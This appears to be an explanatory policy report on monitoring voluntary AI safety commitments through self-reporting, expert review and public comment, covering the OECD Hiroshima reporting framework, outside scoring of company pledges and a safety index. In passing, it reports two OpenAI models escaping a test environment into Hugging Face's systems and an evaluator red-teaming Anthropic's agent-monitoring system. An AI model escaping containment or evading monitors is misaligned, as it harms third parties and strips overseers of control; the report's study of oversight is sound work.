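# Monitoring AI safety standards without state inspectors: reporting, expert review and public comment

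## What monitoring without inspectors involves

Safety standards for advanced AI set out how developers should test, secure and release their most capable systems, and what governments should require of those developers. Many of these standards are voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that are not legally binding. Others are ratified standards, which are treaty terms that a state has formally accepted as binding. Both kinds mostly lack inspection by officials with legal power to enter a site and demand evidence. Monitoring therefore depends on what each party publicly reports about its own conduct, and on what others can do with those reports.

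On 29 September 2026, senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to make sure that their models do not hack into other systems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. If one of the six stopped running the relevant checks without announcing it, no official would have the power to inspect the company, and it is unclear how anyone outside it would know.

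### The review loop

Monitoring without inspectors usually relies on a review loop, a repeated cycle of reporting and questioning that treaty bodies worked out long before AI. For example, a hypothetical developer has published a safety framework, which is a company's own policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. One sentence of the framework promises to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that gives substantial help.

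That sentence is the standard. It leaves a good deal open, such as what "substantial" means and who runs the tests. The developer then writes a self-report on its compliance, stating that it tested its newest model and found no substantial help. Next, the report goes to critical readers, either independent specialists (expert review) or other companies or states under the same standard (peer review). They compare the report with the standard and ask for whatever is missing, such as which tests the developer ran and whether it tested the version that customers got.

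Public comment lets people outside the reporting party contribute evidence. A biologist may have got dangerous answers from the released model, or a former employee may remember that the tests ran a week after launch. They can take this to the reviewers or publish it themselves. The reviewers then publish a finding, because customers, journalists and lawmakers can't act on one they haven't seen. Follow-up to a bad finding can range from asking the same question again the next year to putting the developer on a public list or imposing a penalty. The developer has to address the finding in its next report, which starts the next cycle.

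In an external audit, an outside body, usually hired by the company, assesses whether the company's controls work as stated. The audit can provide evidence for reporting, expert review and public comment, but it does not replace them, because someone still has to publish the result and press the company on it.

### Four failures and where they show

A party can fail in at least four ways, and the loop is much better at catching some of them than others.

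Those who owe a report may not send one. Anyone with a list of who must report, and by when, can see that a report is missing, but the reason is harder to tell. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully met their duty to report annual consumption. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) recounts an expert group's finding that most of the states that failed to report were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. AI companies will find it harder to give that reason. In August 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcer for AI law, sent formal requests to more than 30 AI companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s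 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

A party may also report accurately on a policy whose written terms are inadequate. Expert or peer reviewers can detect this by reading the policy, but only if they compare it with an outside standard. If they check only whether the company did what it promised, a weak promise will pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deploying a system. An auditor could confirm that claim, but readers would learn almost nothing from it. The paper recommends assessing companies against relevant standards, including informal best practice, as well as their own claims.

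A company's practice can also depart from its policy, as when staff skip a test in a busy week or a monitoring tool misses half of what it should flag. Reviewers who read only documents will rarely notice this unless the report contradicts itself, so the evidence has to come through public comment or from someone with access to the company's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators have so far mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. Such tests reveal little about how a developer uses and supervises AI internally. In March 2026 Anthropic let one evaluator from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, attack part of its system for monitoring its own AI agents. In three weeks the evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which even a perfectly honest self-report would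 have left out.

Employees are the other likely source of information, but the law may not protect them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a company may not violate any existing law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. A whistleblower statute that covers only reports of illegal conduct would then not protect an employee who reported such a release.

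A concealed breach is the hardest failure to detect because the party writes its self-report to hide it. Exposure depends on an insider who talks, a victim who complains, or luck. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), engineers, contractors and compliance staff can use the AI Office's anonymous channel to file reports through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The Office's general complaints tool requires identification and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. A state or company trying to hide a breach might interfere with the anonymous channel. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a party that blocks or alters its employees' messages, and suggests that employees visit in person a building secured by the verifier. If every employee stays for the same length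 of time, nobody can tell who talked.

Regulators rely heavily on companies to disclose incidents themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to Gao's report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Hugging Face could have disclosed the breach if OpenAI had not, but when a breach stays inside the company, there is no outside victim to report it.

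### Why there are so few inspectors

Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing among the dangerous or sensitive industries where onsite inspection is common. Such inspection is nearly absent from AI for several reasons, some more important than others.

Sovereignty is the obstacle to inspections between states, because a treaty's inspection clauses, like its other terms, bind a state only with its consent. Some states do consent to inspections. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai contrasts the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the treaty organisation carries out routine and special inspections, with most human rights treaties.

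Secrecy seems to explain the terms on which inspectors enter a company (supervision, vetting, limits on what they take away) better than it explains why AI companies have no inspectors, since inspectors visit banks and drug makers, which also have secrets. AI companies tend to raise trade secrets as an objection to inspection. Evaluators on the premises are likely to see more sensitive material than remote ones, sometimes by accident, and a firm may also fear that they will find something with legal or reputational consequences.

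A shortage of experts is harder to fix. A law can create an inspectorate quickly, but it still has to find people who can examine a frontier model. The EU unit had 36 staff when its new powers were about to take effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Governments also sometimes prefer not to inspect. When he signed the accord, President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

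The EU is the clearest exception. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and request access to them, backed by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information that same month. These powers come close to inspection as this section uses the word, although the Office still begins with what companies write about themselves.

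Monitoring is one of eight jobs that an international body might do, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Four concern science and access: supporting safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Among the international efforts of 2023, the paper listed bodies that built consensus and set standards, and export controls that restricted chips, but nothing that monitored compliance.

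Ho and colleagues also rank monitoring by how intrusive it is. Self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, is the least intrusive. Bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the International Civil Aviation Organization go further. They check whether states have adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether states enforce them. The most intrusive monitoring involves detecting and inspecting large data centres, partly on the model of nuclear safeguards. A review loop starts at the least intrusive end and moves towards the middle as reviewers get to see more and follow-up gets harsher. More intrusive monitoring is harder to get everyone to accept. States in particular may fear that inspectors will pass secrets to their adversaries.

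### Why parties comply, or seem to

Whether repeated rounds of questions and published findings can achieve much without punishment depends on why parties break standards. The debate still centers on two accounts from the study of treaties.

Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally comply with their treaties, and they acknowledge that nobody can measure whether this is true. They ask, for example, how one should score Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They expect compliance because following a settled rule saves the effort of working out each decision afresh, states negotiate terms that suit them, and officials feel bound by law. In their view, wilful violation is rare. More often, the wording leaves room for honest disagreement, or a government passes the necessary law but lacks the money and technicians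 to carry it out. Large changes also take time, so compliance at a given moment can look worse than it is. They judge the regime as a whole by whether compliance stays at an acceptable level, much as American police tolerate motorway traffic at about ten miles an hour over the limit.

If this account is right, the remedy is to clarify the rule, help the party that is struggling and keep everyone's conduct visible, and repeated review without penalties is nearly ideal for this. Part of the account applies easily to AI, because two honest readers can interpret a word like "substantial" in a safety framework differently. Lack of capacity is a weaker excuse for a company with billions in revenue, though even such a company can't run a test that nobody yet knows how to design.

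The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what this shows. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, not realizing that her own orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high compliance rate may therefore show only that the standard requires little. Compliance rates don't measure what the paper calls depth of cooperation, which is how far a standard makes a party depart from what it would have done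 anyway.

Their model of a tariff agreement quantifies this. Two states start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish the other's cheating by withdrawing cooperation for a time. As the promised cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut needs the threat of only two periods of punishment to hold, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but what matters for the dispute is the general result that deeper standards need stronger enforcement.

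The historical evidence is less clear. Downs and colleagues point to the naval arms treaty of the 1920s, under which Japan broke the limits systematically and often in secret, and the United States missed most of the violations. Ambiguity does not easily explain violations like these. They also cite an international regime that limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea from 1954 to 1978, when discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. The regime then switched to requiring special ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator some $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. They credit enforcement, and are probably right in part, but a missing tank is also far easier to spot than a discharge in mid-ocean. Because detection and punishment improved together, the case does not show which of them raised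 compliance.

The selection problem is, if anything, worse for AI than it was for treaties. States have to negotiate a treaty's text with each other, whereas a company that writes its own safety framework sets the standards, carries them out and often checks its own compliance. Even full compliance can be useless. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention the international whaling quotas, which states fully respected while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high.

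### A simple model of the decision

The argument about detection and punishment fits into one inequality, which comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected gain exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Apply this to a self-interested party under a safety standard. Complying costs it c. If it breaches, it saves c but runs a chance p that the review loop exposes the breach, and exposure brings a loss L in customers, reputation or penalties. The expected loss from a breach is p times L, so the party complies when

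c < pL.

The reporting, review, comment and publication steps of the loop together determine p, while L depends mostly on follow-up. The numbers below are invented, and L is $100 million throughout.

| What the party must do | c | p | pL | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a report | $0.2 million | 0.95 | $95 million | Yes |
| Write an adequate policy | $1 million | 0.60 | $60 million | Yes |
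| Follow the policy in practice | $10 million | 0.08 | $8 million | No |
| Follow it, when it could hide a breach | $10 million | 0.02 | $2 million | No |

A party can file its reports on time and publish a respectable policy without following it. An observer who only counted reports and graded policies would still give it full marks.

Suppose the 0.08 is the product of three probabilities: a 0.4 chance that someone outside management notices the breach, a 0.5 chance that this person tells the reviewers, and a 0.4 chance that the reviewers can confirm it and publish. If a safe channel for insiders raises the chance of telling the reviewers to 0.75, p becomes 0.12 and pL becomes $12 million. The party then complies, although nobody has gained any power to inspect. Harsher follow-up would also make the party comply, but L would have to exceed $125 million, or $500 million for the breach that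 the party could hide.

Doubling p and doubling L have the same effect in the formula, but they may not in practice. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence, and adds that none of the prominent theories explains this.

The model also leaves out several other things. It treats every breach as a choice, but some parties misread the standard or cannot meet it, and a larger L changes nothing for them. It ignores any sense of obligation. It also assumes that the loop never finds a compliant party in breach. If the chance of such a false finding is f, the condition becomes c < (p − f)L, so careless reviewing can weaken the reason to comply even when it catches more breaches. Finally, p depends partly on L, because a heavy penalty for what a company admits in its own report gives it a reason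 to admit less, which lowers p.

The most important omission for voluntary commitments is that a company can rewrite or drop a pledge it finds too expensive, accepting some embarrassment, w. It therefore keeps the pledge only if the cost of complying, c, is smaller than both w and the expected loss from being caught in a breach, pL. Better detection alone doesn't raise w, so where w is small, stricter monitoring may lead companies to weaken their pledges instead of improving their conduct.

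## The Hiroshima Process: companies report to the OECD

In May 2023, at a summit in Hiroshima, the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies set up the Hiroshima AI Process to develop common rules for generative AI. By the end of October they had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The code led to a reporting system in which organisations, including OpenAI and a Korean preparatory school, now answer questions about risk.

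The code lists 11 actions. Developers should assess and reduce risks before release, and watch for vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards. They should publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, and disclose their policies for governing risk. They should also invest in security, label AI-generated content, prioritise safety research, apply AI to problems such as climate change and health, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

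Many of these actions are worded so loosely that a reviewer would struggle to show that a company had breached them. According to the list in a June 2026 guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the first action requires only "appropriate" measures against risk, and companies must label AI content only where this is technically feasible.

The code included no way to check who followed it. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento called for ways to monitor how organisations that voluntarily committed to the code applied it, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, a web page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, took on the task. Twenty organisations in 10 countries tested a draft reporting framework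 that summer, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), by Italy's G7 presidency. The OECD opened the finished framework on 7 February 2025.

### What a company files

The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections.

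| Section | Questions | An example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How do you define and classify AI risks? |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | When do you test in secure environments, and how? |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Do you publish your systems' capabilities and limits? |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Do you train staff in your risk policies? |
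| Content authentication | 2 | How do users know they are dealing with AI? |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | What are you doing to limit social and environmental risks? |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Do you support digital literacy? |

Almost all the questions were open-ended, so a company could write one sentence or several pages. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process) estimates that the work takes three to four hours, depending on how much information is readily available. It also tells companies to leave out anything confidential, so the evidence that could settle a doubtful answer will often be missing. At the end, the company ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate.

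The OECD then checks that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. It does not assess the substance of the answers, according to the FAQ in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Answering every question is easy because "not applicable" counts as an answer. The OECD may ask for supporting information in private, though the FAQ does not explain how it would use that information. The OECD publishes each report in full and expects a new one every year.

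The OECD displays the names and logos of organisations that file reports. As a sanction, it may remove an organisation that misses its yearly report, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts out of line with what it reported. The OECD does not look for the last two, so someone else would have to discover them. Its pages describe no procedure for an employee, customer or researcher to dispute a report. The OECD invites feedback from people who have used the framework, while outsiders can read the reports and publish their objections elsewhere.

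### The first cycle

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and by late November there were 24. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes the organisations that sent them. Nine were Japanese and seven American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. The Indian company Infosys sent a 25th report in December.

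The shortest report, by the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, was 9 pages, and the longest, by Microsoft, was 60, according to Bogen and colleagues' appendix. OpenAI's report was 30 pages and Anthropic's was 10.

Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed general policies with details of particular models, and one wrote mostly about specific models. This difference matters for safety because companies release models one at a time, and a company-wide statement about testing could be true of the flagship model but not of a smaller one released in a hurry. Eight organisations answered mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems to use.

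Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped the OECD draw up the framework filed a report in the first cycle. Meta and the French developer Mistral AI, both among the 17, had no report on the OECD's list at the end of November 2026. Neither did xAI or Nvidia, which signed the White House accord alongside Meta that September. Bogen and colleagues name 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments had endorsed the Hiroshima principles but whose companies were not eligible to file.

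### One question, two answers

The first question was how the reporting organisation defines and classifies AI risks, including "unreasonable" ones. OpenAI and Anthropic published their answers on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains over several paragraphs how the company classifies risks. OpenAI rates its models under its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The company says it also weighs the likelihood and impact of each risk against "defined risk thresholds" and classes the risk as acceptable, in need of mitigation or unacceptable. It lists eight kinds of risk that get particular attention, including misuse, privacy and bias.

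Most of the answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) consist of a single sentence referring the reader to a section of the company's online Transparency Hub.

Anyone can check part of OpenAI's answer, because the Preparedness Framework is public and sets out those two levels and what they require. But OpenAI does not state where its thresholds for likelihood and impact lie, who applies them, or whether any model has crossed one. Its answer on testing is easier to check. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo, another independent tester, tested its o1 model, and either could object if that were untrue.

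Readers of Anthropic's report depend on a web page, *Voluntary Commitments*, that the company can edit. In July 2026 the page discussed compliance with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI enacted after Anthropic filed its report. Anyone who follows the link now will therefore find a newer text than the one Anthropic originally relied on, and the OECD can't detect this by checking that links open. The page is quite possibly more informative than OpenAI's paragraphs, but it is a poor record of what Anthropic said in April 2025.

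Neither style helps readers much in judging whether practice matches policy. OpenAI also wrote that it tests unreleased models in environments that meet "high security standards", with restricted access, logging and monitoring. Fifteen months later, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in the Hugging Face breach. The answer may have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it, and it may have concerned other environments. But a reader in 2025 could not judge how secure those environments were, and OpenAI's next report came out only in October 2026.

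### What three studies found

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, written for the OECD, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the first 20 reports section by section. According to the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger technology firms tended to evaluate risk in more advanced ways. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks. Engagement with civil society was less developed than engagement with governments and universities.

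These findings all rest on the organisations' own reports. The OECD's 2025 press release nevertheless opened by announcing that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, although the evidence shows only that they say they are. The less flattering findings are probably more reliable, because a company has little reason to understate its own efforts.

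For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to file reports, seven Japanese companies and four American ones. The interviews took place in April and May 2025 and lasted 30 to 45 minutes each. Most of the interviewees had drafted their company's answers, and they spoke anonymously and gave their own views. The other eight organisations, including Anthropic, did not take part. In June the researchers presented their findings to government officials, academics and most of the interviewees at a meeting in Tokyo.

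Some interviewees had written their reports for international bodies or regulators, and others for business customers or the general public. Many also said that preparing the answers benefited the company internally, because it made departments coordinate and helped them build a shared sense of accountability. An outside reader of the reports could easily miss this benefit. The people who described it had chosen to take part and then agreed to an interview, so it may not hold for a company that files reluctantly.

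Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework and, to reach beyond the participants, collected 110 survey responses from researchers, companies, policymakers and public interest groups. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey can't show what the whole field thinks. Even in this group, which presumably followed AI policy more closely than most, about half had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. The study is the most critical of the three, even though Google, Microsoft and Amazon are donors to Brookings and one author has since joined Amazon's cloud business, as Brookings discloses.

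The main criticism concerns the form's open-ended questions. They let a consultancy with a handful of staff fill in the same form as a frontier developer, and a stricter form would probably have drawn fewer reports. Some of Ema and colleagues' interviewees defended the vagueness for this reason, and because a loose definition of "advanced AI" left room for new developments such as AI agents. But many also complained that they couldn't tell what the OECD was asking or how much detail it wanted.

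This makes it hard for readers to compare companies. If one report covers a single model and another covers the whole firm, their answers may differ only because of scope. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", and the replies often added little detail. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to write that they had policies but gave few details of how they kept personal information out of training data. Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies under heavy public scrutiny, with ample staff to answer, sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones and pointed to documents they had already published. They also noted that a company with strong practices gains little from filing if readers can't see that it is better than its rivals, and that a company with weak practices has good reason to oppose any change that would make the difference visible.

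They also found that most organisations described their governance without separating existing practices from plans and pilots. The 39 questions were in the present tense, so a strict reader might take every answer as a statement of current practice, but none required a company to mark its plans as plans or to say when a practice began. A reader who later learned that a safeguard was missing therefore could not show that the company had claimed to have it at the time. Companies described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test scores.

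One remedy would be to grade the reports. Ema and colleagues showed the Tokyo meeting a set of criteria and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly, fearing that simple scores would discourage companies from taking part. The OECD heard the same complaint, along with the argument that ranking could penalise honesty, since a company that admits a gap may score below one that keeps quiet. Ema and colleagues came to a similar view. They warned that companies would write their reports to score well, and suggested leaving external audit to separate schemes.

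The objection has some merit in a voluntary system, where a company that dislikes its grade can stop filing. A ranking of reports would also partly measure how well companies write. But most of the objectors would themselves have been ranked, and without any public comparison a company faces almost no consequences for a poor report. Outside groups score companies' other safety pledges without asking permission. Bogen and colleagues proposed milder steps, including minimum expectations for each answer, more figures, filters that let readers compare similar organisations, and a note of which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked.

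### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. OECD (2026) describes it as simpler and more structured, with small and medium-sized companies particularly in mind. Organisations now state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy systems, and the OECD marks which questions are for each role. Tick-boxes have replaced much of the free text, though organisations also give written answers.

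The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, makes comparison easier. In 2025 a company could answer the question about secure testing with a general assurance, but the 2026 form gives it a list of measures to tick, including network isolation, limits on outbound internet access and containment of attempts to manipulate the model. An analyst can count the ticks, and a journalist can ask a company why it left a box empty. Another question covers who has the authority to deploy a system, what evidence they need and who must sign off, which is close to what Bogen and colleagues had asked for. The form also has new items on AI agents, including how a company monitors its agents' interactions with other agents.

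Companies still have much of the old flexibility. On secure testing, a company may skip the list and describe its approach in general terms under "other". A tick is also less informative than it seems, because a company that isolates one test from the network can tick the same box as one that isolates every test.

The revision does little to resolve the confusion of current practice with plans. The instructions for naming tools and metrics refer to those "currently in use", but none of the first eleven questions, which cover risk assessment, testing and much of security, separates existing measures from planned ones. Verification has not changed, and the OECD still warns readers that it does not review or verify submissions and that a listing does not certify compliance with the code.

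### Who filed again

By the launch, 57 organisations had pledged to report under the new version, according to the Japanese ministry. The OECD encouraged them to file by 1 September 2026. It published 31 new reports on 2 October and four more in November.

About 20 pledgers, a little over a third, had a new report by 30 November, based on a comparison of the names on the OECD's two lists. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank had pledged but had no new report. The list of reports gives a quarter and a publication date for each one but not the day it arrived, so a few of the 20 may have missed the September date. None of the November reports came from an organisation on the pledge list. Anthropic filed a report although it was not among the named pledgers.

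Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first cycle reported again. By the end of November, the other nine had gone more than a year without a new report, which is one of the OECD's grounds for removing an organisation from its display of participants. Their old reports were still on the public list, with nothing to show that new ones were overdue. It makes sense to keep them as a record of what the companies once claimed, but readers have to work out from the dates who has stopped reporting.

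Nine of the 31 October reports came from organisations in France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch, whereas the first cycle had none from France. Several of these organisations are small firms, so the OECD has had some success in broadening participation, but this adds little to what is known about the companies that build the most capable models.

In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD promises an analysis of the reports received by 1 September, but it does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. Without such an analysis, it is unclear whether the tick-boxes have made the answers more comparable.

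## Outsiders score company pledges from public documents

Companies that file with the OECD answer a common set of questions, but the eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House came with no questionnaire and no general duty to report back. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made the commitments in July 2023, three months before the G7 agreed its code. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Outsiders could judge whether the sixteen kept their commitments only from what the companies chose to publish.

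The companies promised to have testers attack their models, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, make AI-generated sound and images identifiable, publish what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Only the promise to publish what models can do required them to tell the public anything. They said they would keep all eight promises until regulation covered the same issues. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody revoked the commitments.

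### From a pledge to a score

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase from the pledge. Scoring 16 companies took 480 judgements. The researchers used only what the companies had released by 31 December 2024, such as model documentation, blog posts and safety policies. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company in effect controlled its own score through what it published. Two researchers independently scored every item, each giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

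One indicator covered the promise to limit access to model weights to "those whose job function requires it". A company earned the point if its documents showed that only authorised staff who needed the weights for their work could access them. Rules on access to code or data did not count. Anthropic scored zero because the best evidence, its safety framework (the Responsible Scaling Policy), described tools for managing access but did not specifically mention access to the weights.

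The decision to give a zero was close. Anthropic had also written that it was introducing two-party controls and other measures to protect its weights, and that it had a programme against insider threats. These statements earned it the other two points for weight security. The zero means only that the researchers found no public document that met their test. Anthropic would have received the same score whether it had restricted access without spelling that out, had spelled it out on a page that the search missed, or had let staff with no need for the weights open them.

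Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They point out that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to show how they kept their word, and that a company that described its security in full could help a thief. But each of the three points for weight security went to at least one company, which suggests that the others could safely disclose more.

Earning a point doesn't show that a company kept its promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies whose main models make no sound or images automatically received all four points for labelling such content, which account for four of Anthropic's 24 points.

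### The White House results

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Companies scored lowest on weight security, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which is one of the eleven in their text but has all three points in their charts.

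The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted membership itself as evidence for two information-sharing indicators worth almost seven percentage points together. Most of the members are also very large companies with plenty of staff to write up what they do. Some of the low scores among the other companies reflect pledges that hardly fitted them. The White House asked all sixteen companies for essentially the same things, including firms that mostly do not build models and so have few weights to protect.

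The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but two people who each said yes at random about 53% of the time would agree on about half the items. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague pledges, such as "advancing privacy". They ended up giving credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

Outside scorers can reject a company's account of itself, which the OECD does not do. Meta claimed to have kept its pledge to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues did not count that material toward the pledge, because they read the pledge as covering information beyond what is already public, though Meta got the points in another way. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but it got no point because nothing it had published showed that the scheme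 covered its AI systems. The researchers' main proposal is to require companies to publish a report, perhaps six months after making a pledge, on what they did about each part of it and what they changed as a result.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024 sixteen companies made a promise that was easier to check, because it required them to publish a document by a set date. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The others included xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the agreement, which four more companies joined later. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, each signatory had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would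 be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and those thresholds had to be clear enough to tell whether a model had crossed them.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that ran a public tracker of the commitments, announced on 19 February 2025 that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. This test is stricter than checking whether a company published anything, since a framework without usable thresholds would also fail.

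Even on the easier test, many signatories were late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025, ten of them from the original sixteen. Ten months after the deadline, the list did not include IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Outsiders could easily see which policies were missing, but the promise was voluntary and they could not force any company to publish one.

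It is harder to judge a framework's quality than to notice that a company has none. SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates frameworks on how well they identify risks, turn them into measurable thresholds, reduce them, and assign responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) adopted these four criteria and had a panel of academics and policy experts grade nine companies on them. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Mistral, which still had no framework, failed. The panel and the Midas Project agree about Mistral and roughly about xAI. The panel rated Meta somewhat higher than the Midas Project did, but it was grading later documents, including a fuller framework that Meta published in April 2026.

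### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has published its index since 2024, now twice a year. The index covers frameworks and five other areas: risk assessment, current harms, plans for controlling far more capable AI, governance, and information sharing.

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, using company documents, test results and press reports. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas. It publishes the evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can check the evidence behind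 a grade but not how any one expert weighed it.

The table shows the index's overall grades from December 2025 and July 2026, Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House pledges, and METR's list of published frameworks.

| Company | White House pledges, end of 2024 | Framework published by December 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ | C+ |
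| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | D | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | Not graded | F |

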